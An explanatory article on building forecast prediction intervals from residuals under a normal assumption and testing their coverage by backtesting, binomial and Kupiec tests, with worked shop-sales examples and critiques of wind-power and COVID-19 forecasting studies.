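# Testing the coverage of forecast intervals built from residuals under a Gaussian assumption

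## How residuals become a forecast interval

A prediction interval is a range that a forecaster expects to contain a future observation with a stated probability. For example, a shop might have a point forecast of 200 units sold next week and a 95% prediction interval of 177 to 223. The shop's buyer needs the interval as well as the point forecast to decide how much spare stock to include in a cautious order.

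Forecasters often build a forecast interval, called a Gaussian residual interval, from the errors a model made on past data. They calculate the standard deviation of those errors (their typical size), assume that errors follow the normal, or Gaussian, distribution (the bell curve), and extend the interval a fixed number of standard deviations on each side of the point forecast, 1.96 for a 95% interval. This takes a few lines in a spreadsheet, but the method has performed poorly. In *A Simple Method of Computing Prediction Intervals for Time Series Forecasts*, Gardner (1988) used the normal multiplier to compute 95% intervals for 111 series from a forecasting competition, and they contained only 79.1% of the later observations.

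### Errors and residuals

The forecast horizon, h, is the number of time steps from when a forecast is made to the period it covers. With monthly data, a forecast of December's sales has h = 1 if it is made in November and h = 6 if it is made in June. There is no reason to expect the two forecasts to be equally good.

When December's figure arrives, the forecaster subtracts the forecast from it. The difference is an out-of-sample error, provided that December's figure played no part in making the forecast. A residual is also an observation minus a model's value for it, but the forecaster used that observation to fit the model. If the model is an average of ten weeks of sales, its fitted value for week 3 includes the sales of week 3 itself and those of weeks 4 to 10, which nobody could have known in week 3. The textbook section *3.3 Residual diagnostics* points out that the naïve forecast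 is an exception. It repeats the last observation, so it has no parameters to estimate, and its residuals are one-step forecast errors.

*Prediction Intervals* (Chatfield, 1998) distinguishes residuals and out-of-sample errors from the error term in a model's equations, which is theoretical and unobserved. One might expect all three to behave similarly if the forecaster had the correct model and the process being forecast never changed. In practice, out-of-sample errors usually have a larger variance than residuals, so an interval built from residuals tends to be too narrow.

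### The recipe, with ten weeks of sales

Suppose the shop sold these quantities over ten weeks: 208, 188, 204, 221, 194, 183, 201, 214, 190, 197. In the simplest model, sales vary around a fixed level. The best estimate of that level is the average, 200, which is also the forecast for week 11. The residuals are +8, −12, +4, +21, −6, −17, +1, +14, −10 and −3.

The squares of the ten residuals add up to 1,296. Dividing by nine (one less than ten, because the average came from the same ten numbers) gives 144, and the square root of that is the standard deviation, s = 12.

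Next comes the multiplier z, a quantile of the normal distribution. The forecaster first picks a nominal level, the share of outcomes the interval is supposed to contain. For a nominal level of 95%, z is the number of standard deviations that leaves 2.5% of a normal distribution beyond each end. The interval is then

forecast ± z × s

and for the shop it comes out as follows.

| Nominal level | z | z × s | Interval for week 11 |
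|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.674 | 8.1 | 191.9 to 208.1 |
| 80% | 1.282 | 15.4 | 184.6 to 215.4 |
| 95% | 1.960 | 23.5 | 176.5 to 223.5 |
| 99% | 2.576 | 30.9 | 169.1 to 230.9 |

Five of the ten weeks lie inside the 50% interval, eight inside the 80% interval and all ten inside the 95% interval. This is weak evidence that the intervals are accurate, because the forecaster calculated their widths from the same ten numbers. A real test needs outcomes that the forecaster did not use. The share of those outcomes that land inside their intervals is the empirical coverage, and an outcome that lands outside is a miss.

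A 99% interval is 31% wider than a 95% interval, and that figure comes entirely from the assumed normal distribution. None of the ten residuals falls beyond the 95% limits, so they provide no evidence of how far out the rarest weeks lie. Chatfield generally likes the normal formula for its simplicity but, for roughly this reason, would use it to quote 90% or perhaps 80% intervals and avoid the tails.

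### Prediction intervals and confidence intervals

The shop could instead estimate its long-run average weekly sales. That average is fixed but unknown, and a range for a fixed unknown number is a confidence interval. The uncertainty in an average of ten weeks is 12/√10, or about 3.8, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 192.6 to 207.4. Six of the ten weeks fell outside this interval, which is not a flaw, because the interval estimates the long-run average rather than sales in individual weeks.

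More data would narrow the confidence interval much more than the prediction interval. After 1,000 weeks with the same variation, the confidence interval would extend less than one unit either side of the average. The prediction interval would still extend about 23.5 units either side, because a longer record makes the estimate of the average more precise but doesn't reduce the variation from week to week.

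Strictly, an error in forecasting a new observation has both parts in it. Gerbing (2016), in *Assessing Forecasting Error*, works through a regression of share price on earnings per share with ten data points. The residuals have a standard deviation of 9.71. The height of the fitted line, at the earnings figure he picks, has a standard error of 3.55. The two sources of error are independent, so their squares add, and the standard error of a forecast is √(9.71² + 3.55²) = 10.34. With so few points Gerbing also replaces 1.96 by 2.306, from the t-distribution, which allows for s itself being an estimate. The 95% prediction interval around a fitted price of 17.35 then runs from −6.49 to 41.20. A confidence interval for the line at the same place would run from about 9.2 to 25.5. (The negative lower limit is a share price that cannot occur. The bell curve has no floor.)

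The same two corrections would widen the shop's 95% interval from ±23.5 units to about ±28.5, but ten weeks is a very short record. Chatfield thinks switching to the t-distribution makes little difference once a series has more than about 20 observations.

Usage of the term "confidence interval" varies. *Notes on the random walk model* (Nau, 2014) and some standard textbooks use it for a range around a forecast. The important distinction is whether the range is for a value that will later be observed. If it is, a forecaster can count how often the range contained the outcome. A fixed unknown average is never observed, so this count can't be done with real data for a confidence interval around one.

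### How the spread grows with the horizon

So far h has been 1. Under the fixed-level model the horizon hardly matters. Sales in week 30 vary around 200 just as sales in week 11 do, so the same interval works for both. For most series the horizon does matter, and the interval formula needs a separate standard deviation for each horizon.

The standard example is the random walk, in which each value equals the previous one plus a random step, and the steps are independent of one another. The best forecast at every horizon is the last value observed. Nau derives the spread in a few lines. The distance travelled in h periods is the sum of h independent steps. Variances (squared standard deviations) of independent quantities add, so the variance after h periods is h times the variance of one step, and the standard deviation is

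s × √h

A forecast four steps ahead therefore needs an interval twice as wide as a forecast one step ahead. The textbook section *3.5 Prediction intervals* applies this to the Dow Jones index. The last value was 3,830 and the residuals of the naïve forecast had a standard deviation of 22, so the 95% interval for the next value is 3,787 to 3,873. The interval for ten steps ahead is 3,694 to 3,966.

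Exponential smoothing sits between the fixed level and the random walk. It keeps a running estimate of the level and, after each observation, moves that estimate by a fraction α of the latest error. OTexts' *8.5 Innovations state space models for exponential smoothing* sets out the model behind the method, and the growth of the spread follows from it. An observation equals the previous level plus a new error, and the level then shifts permanently by α times that error. Seen from today, the observation h steps ahead equals today's level, plus α times each of the h − 1 errors that come in between, plus one fresh error in full. If each error has variance s², the variances add up to

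s² × [1 + (h − 1)α²]

*7.7 Forecasting with ETS models* gives the same expression under a symbol that looks like a standard deviation, but the expression is a variance, so the interval uses its square root. When α = 1, every error stays in the level permanently, the model becomes a random walk, and the expression reduces to s² × h. For smaller α, the spread grows more slowly. The table gives the factor by which to multiply the one-step standard deviation.

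| Horizon h | α = 0.1 | α = 0.3 | α = 0.5 | α = 1 (random walk) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 1.01 | 1.13 | 1.32 | 2.00 |
| 12 | 1.05 | 1.41 | 1.94 | 3.46 |
| 20 | 1.09 | 1.65 | 2.40 | 4.47 |

The square-root rule is easy to remember, and people often apply it where it doesn't hold. Chatfield warns that it is "true only for a random walk model" and can be seriously wrong elsewhere, and he had already advised against such "approximate" formulae in *Calculating Interval Forecasts* (1993). As the table shows, for a series that calls for smoothing with α = 0.3, the rule makes an interval 20 steps ahead 2.7 times too wide. It can also make intervals too narrow. If the forecaster adds a drift, an average change per step estimated from T past observations, the factor for h steps ahead becomes √(h(1 + h/T)). With h = 10 and T = 40, this factor is 3.54, while the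 plain rule gives 3.16.

The choice of model can therefore affect the interval more than the arithmetic does. If we treat the shop's ten weeks of sales as a random walk, the residuals are the weekly changes, which have a typical size of 18. The forecast for four weeks ahead is last week's figure, 197, and the 95% interval runs from about 126 to 268. The fixed-level model gave an interval a third as wide from the same data, 176.5 to 223.5. The sales keep returning towards 200, which counts against the random walk, but ten weeks of data is little evidence. Chatfield describes a real case in which two models fitted a series plausibly, one that let the series wander and one that pulled it back to a fixed mean. The first model's intervals were much wider but more realistic, because the series rose sharply near its end.

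Lunsford and West (2024) studied the same choice over very long horizons, using annual data on ten macroeconomic variables from several countries. At 10 and 25 years ahead, the random walk gave reasonably well-calibrated forecast distributions for variables that plausibly have no stable mean, and a model that assumes a return to a stable mean did so for variables that plausibly have one. At 50 years, none of their six models worked well.

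A forecaster can also estimate the error variance at each horizon directly, without a formula. Gardner ran the fitted model through the past data, collected its errors at each horizon from one to 18 steps ahead, and computed a separate variance for each. In Chatfield's view, this approach often works reasonably well, but the estimates become unreliable when the series is short and the horizon is long. They sometimes even fall as the horizon increases, and he suggests averaging them over neighbouring horizons.

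### What a good interval would do

The simplest requirement for a set of 95% intervals is average calibration, which means that 95% of outcomes fall inside them when all the forecasts are pooled. Pooling can hide large differences in coverage between groups of forecasts. Suppose the shop issues 100 weekly intervals and sees five misses, the expected number, but four of them come in the 20 weeks that contain a public holiday. Coverage is then 80% in holiday weeks and almost 99% in ordinary weeks. The shop knew from the calendar which weeks had holidays, so it could have widened the intervals for those weeks and narrowed the others.

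Conditional calibration rules this out. It requires coverage to equal the nominal level within every group or period that the forecaster could have identified when making the forecast. Weeks in which a burst pipe closed the shop will show very poor coverage, but they do not count as a group because nobody could have identified them beforehand. Chatfield credits Christoffersen with a framework for judging intervals in this way. Its basic idea is that intervals should be fairly narrow in stable times and wider in volatile ones.

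Making intervals wider is an easy way to increase coverage of either kind. An interval of 0 to 10,000 units would never miss, but it would be too wide to help anyone decide how much to order. Sharpness is how narrow the intervals are. It depends only on the forecasts, so a forecaster can measure it before the outcomes are known, whereas measuring calibration requires the outcomes. The interval score combines sharpness and calibration in one number by adding a penalty for each miss to the interval's width.

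### What the recipe assumes

A Gaussian residual interval has the right coverage in every period only if five conditions hold. Each condition produces a different pattern in a coverage test when it fails.

The errors must average zero, because an interval that extends equally far on both sides of the forecast makes sense only if the forecast is not systematically high or low. Residuals can't be used to check this. As OTexts' *7.3 Evaluating the regression model* notes, the residuals of a regression with an intercept always add up to zero. The shop's ten residuals do too, and would have whatever the sales had been.

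The standard deviation must also match that of future errors at the horizon being forecast. The usual formulae give this value if the forecaster's model is correct, an assumption that Lee and Scholtes (2013) identify as the basis of the traditional approach.

The errors must also be normally distributed, because a range of 1.96 standard deviations on either side of the mean covers 95% of a normal distribution but of few others. Chatfield advises checking for asymmetry and for heavy tails, meaning more very large errors than a normal distribution with the same standard deviation would produce.

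The spread of the residuals must also stay constant. Nau illustrates this with the daily exchange rate between the dollar and the euro from 1999 to August 2009. Using the whole period to estimate the size of a daily step, he gets a 95% interval for the rate four weeks later of 1.350 to 1.486. Using only the data since January 2008, which include the financial crisis, he gets 1.306 to 1.530, which is about 65% wider, although the point forecast and the formula are the same. The forecaster has to decide how much past data to use, because the formula does not specify it.

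Last, the future must resemble the past. Chatfield cites the sudden breaks in economic series that followed the 1973 oil crisis and the 1990 Gulf War, and doubts that any method of computing intervals would work across such a break. He recommends that forecasters tell users explicitly that the interval assumes "the future is like the past with all the dangers this entails".

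## Counting hits and misses, and what the count can prove

In a backtest, the forecaster goes back to an earlier date, computes the interval the method would have given using only data up to that date, and checks whether the outcome fell inside it. Repeating this over many dates gives a list of hits and misses, and the share of hits is the empirical coverage. The usual mistakes are letting later data leak into the forecasts and drawing overly strong conclusions from a short list.

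### The procedure

1. Choose the forecast dates before seeing any results, leaving enough data before the first date to fit the model. A regular schedule, such as every week, stops anyone from picking convenient dates.
2. At each date, refit the model and recalculate the standard deviation, using only data that existed on that date.
3. Issue an interval for each horizon and each nominal level under test, and store both limits.
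4. Compare each interval with the outcome, and record a hit, a miss above or a miss below.
5. For each horizon and each nominal level, divide the number of hits by the number of forecasts.

A backtest for the shop might begin like this, with the ten weeks of sales as the starting data.

| Week forecast | Data used | 95% interval | Sales | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | weeks 1–10 | 176.5 to 223.5 | 229 | miss above |
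| 12 | weeks 1–11 | 174.5 to 230.8 | 185 | hit |
| 13 | weeks 1–12 | 172.5 to 229.8 | 207 | hit |

The high sales in week 11 raised the standard deviation from 12 to 14.4, so the next interval was wider. A shop using the method week by week would have made the same adjustment, so the backtest has to make it too. If the backtest used one standard deviation calculated from the whole record, week 11's sales would affect the width of the interval they are tested against.

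Some leaks are harder to spot. Statistical agencies revise their figures, so a backtest that uses today's database may give the model numbers that nobody had at the time. The choice of model can also leak future data into the forecasts. If a forecaster chose exponential smoothing with α = 0.3 because it did best over the full record, refitting the level every week does not remove that hindsight.

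The outcome must also be the quantity that the interval describes. For example, banks test value-at-risk, a one-sided limit that trading losses should exceed only rarely, such as on 1% of days. The limit applies to the portfolio a bank holds at the end of one day, but the next day's profit or loss also reflects new trades and fees. In its *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996), the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank supervision, warns that trading during the day can cause misses even when the model is accurate, and that steady fee income can hide misses caused by errors in the model. The Committee urges banks to test against both the actual result and the result they would have had with unchanged positions. Its current rules require both tests and use the larger number of misses.

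Coverage needs to be averaged separately for each horizon because coverage errors at different horizons can cancel. With 120 weeks of sales and a first forecast at the end of week 20, the shop gets 100 results one week ahead and 97 results four weeks ahead. If the one-week intervals are too wide and the four-week intervals too narrow, the pooled coverage could still be 95%.

The direction of the misses matters for a similar reason. A 95% Gaussian interval should leave 2.5% of outcomes above it and 2.5% below. Suppose 100 forecasts produce ten misses, nine of them above the interval. If the forecasts were centred correctly and the errors were symmetric, each independent miss would be equally likely to fall on either side, and a split at least this lopsided would occur only about 2% of the time. The shop's forecasts are probably too low, or its errors are skewed upwards. Widening the interval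 equally on both sides would not fix either problem well.

### Why coverage on the fitting data is not a test

The shop's ten original weeks could not test the interval, because their residuals set its width. A longer fitting record would have the same weakness, because at most 26% of any set of residuals (1 divided by 1.96²) can lie more than 1.96 of their own standard deviations from zero. Even a very bad model therefore gets at least 74% coverage on its fitting data.

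A model can also get perfect coverage by overfitting. A curve with ten adjustable coefficients can pass exactly through all ten weeks of sales. Its residuals and their standard deviation are then zero, so the intervals have no width but still contain every observation. An interval built the same way for week 11 would almost certainly miss the actual sales.

The same problem arises when a forecaster tries several settings and keeps one because its intervals reached 95% coverage on past data. Even if the forecaster made each interval without using its outcome, the choice of setting did use the outcomes. Reaching 95% was the criterion for that choice, so testing the coverage requires further data.

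### The sampling error of a coverage figure

Even a perfect 95% interval will rarely show exactly 95% coverage. If each forecast has probability p of a hit, and the results are independent, then the number of hits in n forecasts follows a binomial distribution. The standard error of the empirical coverage, which is its typical distance from p, is

√(p(1 − p)/n)

For p = 0.95 and n = 100 this is √(0.0475/100) = 0.022, or 2.2 percentage points.

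| Number of forecasts | Standard error, in points | Range within 1.96 standard errors of 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4.9 | 85.4% to 100% |
| 100 | 2.2 | 90.7% to 99.3% |
| 250 | 1.4 | 92.3% to 97.7% |
| 1,000 | 0.7 | 93.6% to 96.4% |
| 10,000 | 0.2 | 94.6% to 95.4% |

Halving the standard error takes four times as many forecasts. The normal approximation fails in the first row, where it would put the upper limit at 104.6% even though coverage cannot exceed 100%.

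The table starts from a known true coverage, but in practice the forecaster has only an observed coverage and wants a range for the true one. Calculating the standard error from the observed share and going 1.96 standard errors either way works badly near 100%. After 20 hits in 20 forecasts, the estimated standard error is zero, so the range would run from 100% to 100%.

The Wilson interval avoids this by calculating the standard error from each candidate for the true coverage. It contains every value of p that lies within z standard errors of the observed share, with the standard error worked out at that p. Solving the resulting quadratic equation gives

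[ q + z²/2n ± z√(q(1 − q)/n + z²/4n²) ] / (1 + z²/n)

where q is the observed coverage and z is 1.96 for a 95% range. For 20 hits in 20, the range is 83.9% to 100%. For 18 hits in 20 it is 69.9% to 97.2%, and for 90 hits in 100 it is 82.6% to 94.5%. The last two have the same observed coverage of 90%, but only the range from 100 forecasts excludes 95%.

*The long road to calibrated prediction uncertainty in computational chemistry* (Pernot, 2022) tests coverage with a version of the Wilson interval that has a small correction for hits being whole numbers. One example is a method for calculating the vibrational energy that molecules keep even at absolute zero. Its developers gave 95% intervals and checked them on 99 molecules. Coverage was 92%, or 91 hits. The uncorrected Wilson range is about 85% to 96%, which includes 95%, and Pernot also finds no significant difference from 95%. The intervals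 could be right, or they could be missing two or three times as often as they should.

### Kupiec's test

Kupiec (1995), in *Techniques for verifying the accuracy of risk measurement models*, proposed a test that became standard for value-at-risk, and it works equally well for two-sided intervals. Campbell (2005), in *A Review of Backtesting and Backtesting Procedures*, sets it out. The test compares two explanations of the misses: that the true miss rate is the claimed one, and that it is whatever rate fits the data best. With x misses in n forecasts and a claimed miss rate m, the statistic is

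LR = 2 × [ x ln((x/n)/m) + (n − x) ln((1 − x/n)/(1 − m)) ]

The likelihood ratio statistic, LR, is zero when the observed miss rate equals the claimed rate, and it grows as the observed rate moves further above or below the claimed one. If the claimed rate is right and n is large, LR follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom, which exceeds 3.84 5% of the time. A forecaster who accepts a 5% risk of rejecting a correct interval therefore rejects when LR is above 3.84.

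If 10 of 100 outcomes fall outside their 95% intervals, the observed miss rate is 0.10, compared with the claimed 0.05. The first term is then 10 × ln(0.10/0.05) = 6.93, and the second is 90 × ln(0.90/0.95) = −4.87. Doubling their sum, 2.065, gives 4.13. This is slightly above 3.84, so the test rejects the claim of 95% coverage.

With two misses in 20 forecasts, the miss rate is also 10%, but the statistic is only 0.83. This is a fifth of its value for ten misses in 100, because the statistic is proportional to n when the miss rate is fixed. Ten misses in 100 are 7.9 times as likely if the true miss rate is 10% as they are if it is 5%, while two misses in 20 are only 1.5 times as likely.

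The 3.84 cutoff comes from large-sample theory, and Lopez (1999), in *Regulatory Evaluation of Value-at-Risk Models*, warns that it can be inappropriate in small samples. Exact binomial calculations show that the test rejects a correct 95% interval 6.5% of the time with 100 forecasts and 1.6% of the time with 20, instead of the intended 5%. A result as close to the cutoff as 4.13 therefore deserves some caution.

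Campbell also describes a simpler test, which divides the gap between the observed and claimed miss rates by the standard error. It gives 2.29 for ten misses in 100 and 1.03 for two in 20, against a cutoff of 1.96, so the two tests agree in these cases. The simpler test has an advantage when there are no misses, because Kupiec's formula then includes the logarithm of zero.

A short run without misses is weak evidence that intervals are too wide. A correct 95% interval gives 20 hits in 20 forecasts 36% of the time, and the probability of an unbroken run of hits doesn't drop below 5% until the run reaches 59. Larger tests can show that intervals are too wide. Pernot tested two versions of an uncertainty model for chemical reaction rates on 212 reactions, and the 95% intervals from both versions had 99% coverage. Each version had two or three misses, compared with about eleven expected from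 a correct interval. Kupiec's statistic is at least 7.9, so chance is a poor explanation for the difference.

### How many forecasts a test needs

When a test doesn't reject a set of intervals, it may have had little chance of doing so even if their coverage was wrong. That chance is the test's power. Suppose a set of 95% intervals has a true coverage of 90%, so they miss twice as often as they should. Kupiec's test rejects them 13% of the time with 20 forecasts and 55% of the time with 100.

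A forecaster can work out the required number in advance. The test rejects, roughly, when the observed coverage is more than 1.96 standard errors below 95%. For an 80% chance of landing below that line, the true coverage must be a further 0.84 standard errors below it. The standard error is 0.218/√n if the true coverage is 95% and 0.300/√n if it is 90%. The gap of 0.05 has to hold both distances:

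0.05 = (1.96 × 0.218 + 0.84 × 0.300)/√n

This gives √n = 13.6, so n is about 185. Because misses come in whole numbers, the exact power at 185 is slightly lower, about 76%. The same calculation for other values of the true coverage gives the following.

| True coverage of a 95% interval | Independent forecasts needed for 80% power |
|---|---|
| 94% | 3,930 |
| 93% | 1,030 |
| 90% | 185 |
| 85% | 53 |
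| 80% | 26 |

A test on a few dozen forecasts can detect a severe coverage error but not a moderate one. A shop with weekly data would need more than three and a half years of sales to collect 185 forecasts. Coverage that is too high also takes many forecasts to detect. Pernot puts the minimum at 150 cases for an 80% chance of telling 99% coverage from 95%.

Bank supervisors face a harder version of the problem because they test 99% limits with a year of daily results. The Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach* gives the probabilities for 250 independent days. Selected figures from it show how these probabilities change as the supervisor allows more misses before rejecting a bank's model.

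| Reject the model at | Chance of rejecting a correct 99% limit | Chance of accepting a limit that covers 98% | Chance of accepting a limit that covers 97% | Chance of accepting a limit that covers 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 or more misses | 45.7% | 12.2% | 1.9% | 0.0% |
| 5 or more misses | 10.8% | 43.9% | 12.8% | 0.5% |
| 7 or more misses | 1.4% | 76.4% | 37.5% | 3.1% |
| 10 or more misses | 0.0% | 97.0% | 77.9% | 19.5% |

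No single cutoff keeps every error small, so the Basel Committee used three zones. Up to four misses put a bank in the green zone, five to nine in the amber zone, and ten or more in the red zone. In the amber zone, the multiplier that helps set the bank's required capital rises with each miss, and supervisors should invite the bank to supply more information about its model before they act. A forecaster outside banking can also use a middle zone, where the right response is to collect more data.

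The gap between 99% and 97% may look too small to worry about, but it isn't. With normal errors, a limit that covers 99% lies 2.33 standard deviations out and one that covers 97% lies 1.88 out, so the correct limit is almost 25% larger. Campbell cites Kupiec's finding that the test detects this fault 65% of the time with one year of daily data and about 90% of the time with two. (Campbell gives the cutoff as eight misses in a year. Kupiec's statistic already passes 3.84 at seven, and the 65% fits a cutoff of seven.)

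Lopez ran 1,000 simulations of 500 forecasts each, with data from a known process. He compared Kupiec's test with two more elaborate ones. In most of the cases he examined, the tests had less than a 75% chance of rejecting a wrong model.

Testing conditional calibration takes still more data, because each group of forecasts needs its own test. If 10% of the shop's weeks contain a public holiday, it would take 1,850 weeks to collect 185 holiday forecasts. Pernot sets the number of groups so that each has about 150 cases where the data allow, and he warns that tests on small groups can give a false impression of good calibration. With only 99 molecules, he sorted the data by stated uncertainty and tested overlapping halves. Coverage rose from 84% where the stated uncertainty was smallest to 100% where it was largest, a trend hidden by the overall figure of 92%. This suggests that the small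 uncertainties are too small and the large ones too large, but the evidence is tentative because each half has only about 50 molecules.

### Overlapping horizons and shared shocks

All of these calculations assume independent results. Forecasts more than one step ahead usually break that assumption, even when the intervals are exactly right.

Suppose sales follow a random walk and the shop issues a four-week forecast every week. The error of the forecast for week 24, made in week 20, is the sum of the random steps in weeks 21 to 24. The error of the next forecast, for week 25, is the sum of the steps in weeks 22 to 25. The two errors share three of their four steps, so a large jump in week 23 could push both outcomes outside their intervals. In general, h-step forecasts made k periods apart share h − k steps if k is less than h, and none otherwise.

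The variance of a sum is the sum of the variances plus twice the covariance of every pair. If ρₖ is the correlation between the results (hit or miss) of forecasts made k periods apart, the variance of the empirical coverage becomes

p(1 − p)/n × [ 1 + 2 × Σ (1 − k/n)ρₖ ]

where the sum runs from k = 1 to h − 1. The factor 1 − k/n is there because n forecasts contain only n − k pairs that are k periods apart. If the correlations last beyond h − 1, the sum must continue for as long as they do. Dividing n by the expression in square brackets gives the effective sample size, the number of independent forecasts that would have the same sampling error.

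For the four-week forecasts, errors one, two and three weeks apart have correlations of 0.75, 0.50 and 0.25. The correlations between misses are smaller, because two errors can be similar without both falling outside their intervals. For 95% intervals and normal errors, they are about 0.35, 0.14 and 0.03. With 100 forecasts, the expression in brackets is 2.04, so the effective sample size is about 49 and the standard error of the miss rate rises from 2.2 to 3.1 percentage points. Dividing Kupiec's statistic for ten misses by the same factor, as a rough correction, reduces it from 4.13 to about 2.0, so ten misses in 100 are only weak evidence that the intervals are too narrow.

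Using only every fourth forecast would remove the overlap, but it would leave 25 results. Keeping all 100 and correcting the standard error is better. To make the correction, the forecaster has to know or estimate the correlations, and a record with ten misses gives very rough estimates of them. Overlap reduces the effective sample size more at longer horizons. Under the same assumptions, ten years of monthly forecasts made a year ahead provide 120 results but an effective sample size of about 22.

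One-step forecasts do not overlap in this way, so if their misses cluster, the fault is in the intervals. Kupiec's test cannot detect clustering because it uses only the total number of misses, but there are separate tests for it.

Testing many series at once can also make the sample seem larger than it is. Suppose a chain with 50 shops tests its weekly intervals for 20 weeks and gets 1,000 results. If a snowstorm keeps customers at home one week, 40 shops may miss together, and those misses aren't independent. The chain has observed only 20 weeks of weather, holidays and economic news. If most of each shop's error comes from causes that all the shops share, the effective sample size is much closer to 20 than to 1,000. A simple remedy is to calculate the share of shops that missed each week and estimate the sampling error from how much those shares vary, allowing for overlap if the horizon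 is longer than one week.

A large shortfall in coverage can be statistically significant even if the observations within each series are not counted as independent. Gardner's 95% intervals covered 79.1% of later observations across 111 series, a shortfall of 15.9 points. If each series counted as only one independent result, the standard error would be 2.1 points, and the shortfall would still be more than seven times that.

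### A wind-power study with 93% coverage

Ali, Sufyan and colleagues (2026), in *A robust multi-location evaluation of a machine learning framework*, trained several models to predict wind power from weather data at four sites. For the best-performing model, they used the standard deviation of the validation residuals to build 95% Gaussian intervals around the predictions. They found that the intervals contained 93% of the outcomes and considered this satisfactory.

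Whether the missing two points are noise depends on the number of forecasts, which Ali and colleagues do not state for this check. Each site has about 43,300 records after outliers are removed, and for their main tests they held out 20% of the data. If they used one site's test set for the intervals, the count covers roughly 8,650 forecasts. The standard error would then be 0.23 points. The shortfall would be more than eight times that, and Kupiec's statistic would be about 65, so chance would be a very unlikely explanation.

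The weather in one hour resembles the weather in the next, so 8,650 hourly results would carry less information than 8,650 independent ones. At 93% coverage, Kupiec's statistic passes 3.84 with about 510 independent forecasts, so correlation would have to cut the effective sample size by a factor of 17 to make the shortfall consistent with chance. That is possible if spells of hard-to-forecast weather last for days, but it is unlikely. A real shortfall of this size would still be modest in practice, because with normal errors, intervals only about 8% wider would restore 95% coverage.

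The 93% is less trustworthy than its sample size might suggest. Ali and colleagues do not say whether they measured coverage on the same residuals they used to calculate the standard deviation. If they did, the figure is coverage on the fitting data. They also do not say whether the test hours came after the training hours. A random split would put neighbouring hours with almost identical weather into both sets, making the errors look smaller than in real forecasting.

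The reported widths are also hard to reconcile with the reported errors. The average interval is 35.61 wide, which implies a standard deviation of about 9.1. XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, was one of the two most accurate models in the study, and its typical error (root mean squared error) ranges from 15.5 to 20.0 across the four sites. If errors of that size were normally distributed, intervals this narrow would cover only 63% to 75% of outcomes. The other leading model had typical errors above 100. The 93% coverage figure probably describes a different set of predictions from those in the accuracy tables, so it is weak evidence about how the intervals would perform in use.

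### A COVID-19 study that tested on later data

Xiong, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *A decoupled ensemble framework for real-time nowcasting of COVID-19 case numbers*, provide a much clearer test. They forecast daily confirmed cases in Hong Kong zero to 14 days ahead. From those forecasts they estimated the reproductive number (the average number of people each infected person infects) up to seven days ahead. Their main forecast at each date averaged the forecasts of the three models that had been most accurate until then.

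Most of their models do not produce intervals, so the authors assumed normal errors and estimated the standard deviation from the residuals in a rolling window of recent days. For each model they chose the smallest window whose 95% intervals reached at least 95% coverage in the training period, February to May 2022. They then measured the coverage of 90% intervals on data from July to December 2022, which they had not used to choose the window.

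| Forecast | Nominal level | Coverage in the test period |
|---|---|---|
| Daily cases | 90% | 79.0% |
| Reproductive number | 90% | 74.0% |

The case intervals missed about twice as often as they should have, and the reproductive number intervals missed more than two and a half times as often as they should have. Coverage also fell as the forecast horizon grew.

Forecasting cases at every horizon on each of the 184 test days gives about 2,760 forecasts, but they overlap heavily, and one unexpected turn in the epidemic affects all the horizons together. By Kupiec's formula, 79% coverage of a 90% interval becomes significant with 37 independent forecasts, and 74% coverage with 19. If the errors 14 days ahead overlapped as random-walk errors do, the 184 forecasts at that horizon would count as about 30 independent ones, and those at shorter horizons would count as more. Coverage at the longest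 horizons was also below the 79% average, so fewer forecasts would be enough to show a fault there. The estimates of the reproductive number overlap further because each uses a seven-day window of infections, but their coverage also fell further below 90%. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation for either result.

The training period included the steep rise of early 2022, when daily cases peaked at around 60,000. The test period had slower growth, a decline and a second rise, with no comparable surge. The intervals therefore fell short of their nominal coverage in conditions that were, if anything, easier. Xiong and colleagues caution that forecast performance may not hold during abrupt growth, and recommend that practitioners recalibrate the intervals on local data.

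## When the estimated spread is too small

The 90% intervals for Hong Kong's daily cases contained only 79% of outcomes. If the forecasts were right on average and their errors were normal, the true standard deviation was about 1.31 times the estimated one. The intervals extended 1.645 estimated standard deviations on each side of the forecast, and a normal variable falls within 1.254 true standard deviations of its mean 79% of the time, so the ratio is 1.645/1.254.

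The table works in the other direction, from the ratio to the coverage.

| True standard deviation ÷ claimed one | 50% interval | 80% interval | 95% interval | 99% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 46% | 76% | 93% | 98% |
| 1.25 | 41% | 69% | 88% | 96% |
| 1.5 | 35% | 61% | 81% | 91% |
| 2 | 26% | 48% | 67% | 80% |

When the spread is too small and nothing else is wrong, coverage falls short at every nominal level, about as many observations fall above the intervals as below them, and the same ratio of true to estimated spread accounts for the shortfall at each level. Gardner's normal intervals come fairly close to this pattern. His 90% intervals contained 72.9% of later observations, which implies a ratio of 1.49, and his 95% intervals contained 79.1%, which implies 1.56. If two levels gave very different ratios, the shape of the errors would be a more likely cause.

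### Fitting and measuring with the same data

When the shop averages ten weeks of sales, each week pulls the average slightly towards itself, so the residuals are, on the whole, a little smaller than the distances from the true long-run level. Next week's sales aren't part of that average, so the error in forecasting them combines their distance from the true level with the error in the average.

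If weekly sales are independent with variance σ², then with n weeks of data

variance of a residual = σ² × (1 − 1/n)

variance of a forecast error = σ² × (1 + 1/n)

With ten weeks of data, the residuals have variance 0.9σ² and the forecast errors have variance 1.1σ². In a regression with p coefficients, p/n replaces 1/n on average, as long as the new cases have the same predictor values as the old ones. With five coefficients and 20 observations, the variances are 0.75σ² and 1.25σ², so the standard deviation of the forecast errors is 29% larger than that of the residuals.

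Dividing the sum of squares by n − p instead of n, as the shop did when it divided by nine, corrects the first variance but not the second. The standard deviation of the regression's forecast errors would still be 12% larger than the corrected estimate.

### A 95% interval from ten observations

Even if sales are normally distributed around a fixed level, the shop uses that model, and nothing changes, the shop still has to estimate the level and the spread from ten weeks of sales.

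Dividing the forecast error by s × √(1 + 1/10) gives a quantity that follows Student's t-distribution with nine degrees of freedom, which resembles the normal but has more probability far from zero. Dividing the interval's limits, ±1.96s, by the same factor gives ±1.96/√1.1 = ±1.87. About 90.5% of the t-distribution lies within those limits, so the shop's 95% interval would miss about 9.5% of the time instead of 5%.

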